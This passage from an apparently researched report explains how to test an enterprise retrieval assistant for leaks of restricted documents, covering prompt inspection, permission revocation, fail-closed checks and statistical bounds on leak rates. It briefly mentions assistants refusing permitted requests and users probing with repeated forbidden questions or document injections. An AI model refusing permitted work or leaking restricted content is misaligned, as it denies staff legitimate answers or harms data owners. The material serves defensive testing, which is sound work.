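**The assembled prompt.** AppSec Labs' testers establish whether filtering happens before the search, after it or not at all. In the firm's view, a system that searches widely and then "asks the model to be discreet has no access control". A test that checks only the answers can miss this flaw. Suppose 300 forbidden questions put the memo into 60 prompts, but the model reveals the terms in only three answers. The leakage rate is 1% in the answers and 20% in the prompts. A more persistent user or a newer model might expose the terms in some of the other 57 cases. Software can check the prompts by comparing the identifier of each retrieved document with the test user's permissions.

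To test revocation, the testers give a user access to a marked document, confirm that the assistant answers from it, then remove the access and repeat the question every minute. They should test removal from a group, from the file's ACL and from its folder, and repeat the tests in a conversation that is already open. If the company copies permissions every six hours, the test has to last longer than six hours. Changing the marked figure just after removing access helps show where a later answer came from. If the user gets the new figure, the assistant has read the updated document. If the user gets the old one, it probably came from a cached answer, a saved conversation or an index that hasn't been updated.

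To check how the system handles broken controls, the testers turn off the permission service, send an expired token and delete the search filter on a test copy. The system should refuse the request in the first two cases. The third should produce no visible change, because the live check before prompt assembly should remove whatever the search wrongly returns.

Surapani and colleagues report that studies almost always omit how often systems refuse permitted requests. Testers should collect ordinary questions from each group of staff and count how many of the permitted ones the assistant fails to answer.

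The saved prompts help explain these failures. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a rule that attributes a wrong answer to the search if the retrieved text lacked what the answer needed, and to the model if the text was there but the answer contradicted it. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, the rule identified the cause 91% of the time, though the scores it uses would be less reliable in a real system. The company can sort refusals similarly. If the manager gets a refusal and the memo isn't in the prompt, someone should check the manager's group membership and the ranking. If the memo is in the prompt, the model or an output filter caused the refusal.

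The whole set of tests should be run again on a schedule. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a provider can update a model without telling its customers, and that changes to the document collection can also alter results.

### What zero leaks proves

Suppose the company runs 300 forbidden probes and finds no leaks. The leakage rate may still be above zero, because a system that leaks rarely can pass 300 probes by luck. If the true rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

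p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 300 probes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

| Independent probes, none of which leaked | 95% upper bound on the leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test of 300 forbidden questions with no leaks is less reassuring than it sounds, because the leak rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10 forbidden questions a day, that would mean a leak about every ten days. A single leak in the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, but it would also give the company a specific fault to fix.

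The calculation assumes that the probes are independent. If the testers write 10 questions and have a model produce 30 paraphrases of each, the 300 probes may provide only a little more information than 10 would. In the worst case, where all the paraphrases of a question succeed or fail together, the bound is 26%. Spreading the probes over many documents, folders, readers and languages makes the result more informative.

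The probes must also resemble the questions that worry the company. A bound based on polite questions about severance doesn't apply to a colleague who reads each refusal and tries again, or to an injection in a document type that the testers left out. The bound also stops applying when the model or search software changes, and the count must then start again.

The company can check all the permission records rather than a sample. With 500 employees and 5,000 documents, there are 2.5 million combinations of reader and document, and software can compare the index's decision with SharePoint's for each one. The comparison finds every copying error present when it runs, but it can't find a memo that somebody has mislabelled in SharePoint. The company can't test a guardrail exhaustively, because the guardrail's decision depends on the wording of the question, and people can word a question about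 severance in too many ways to test them all.
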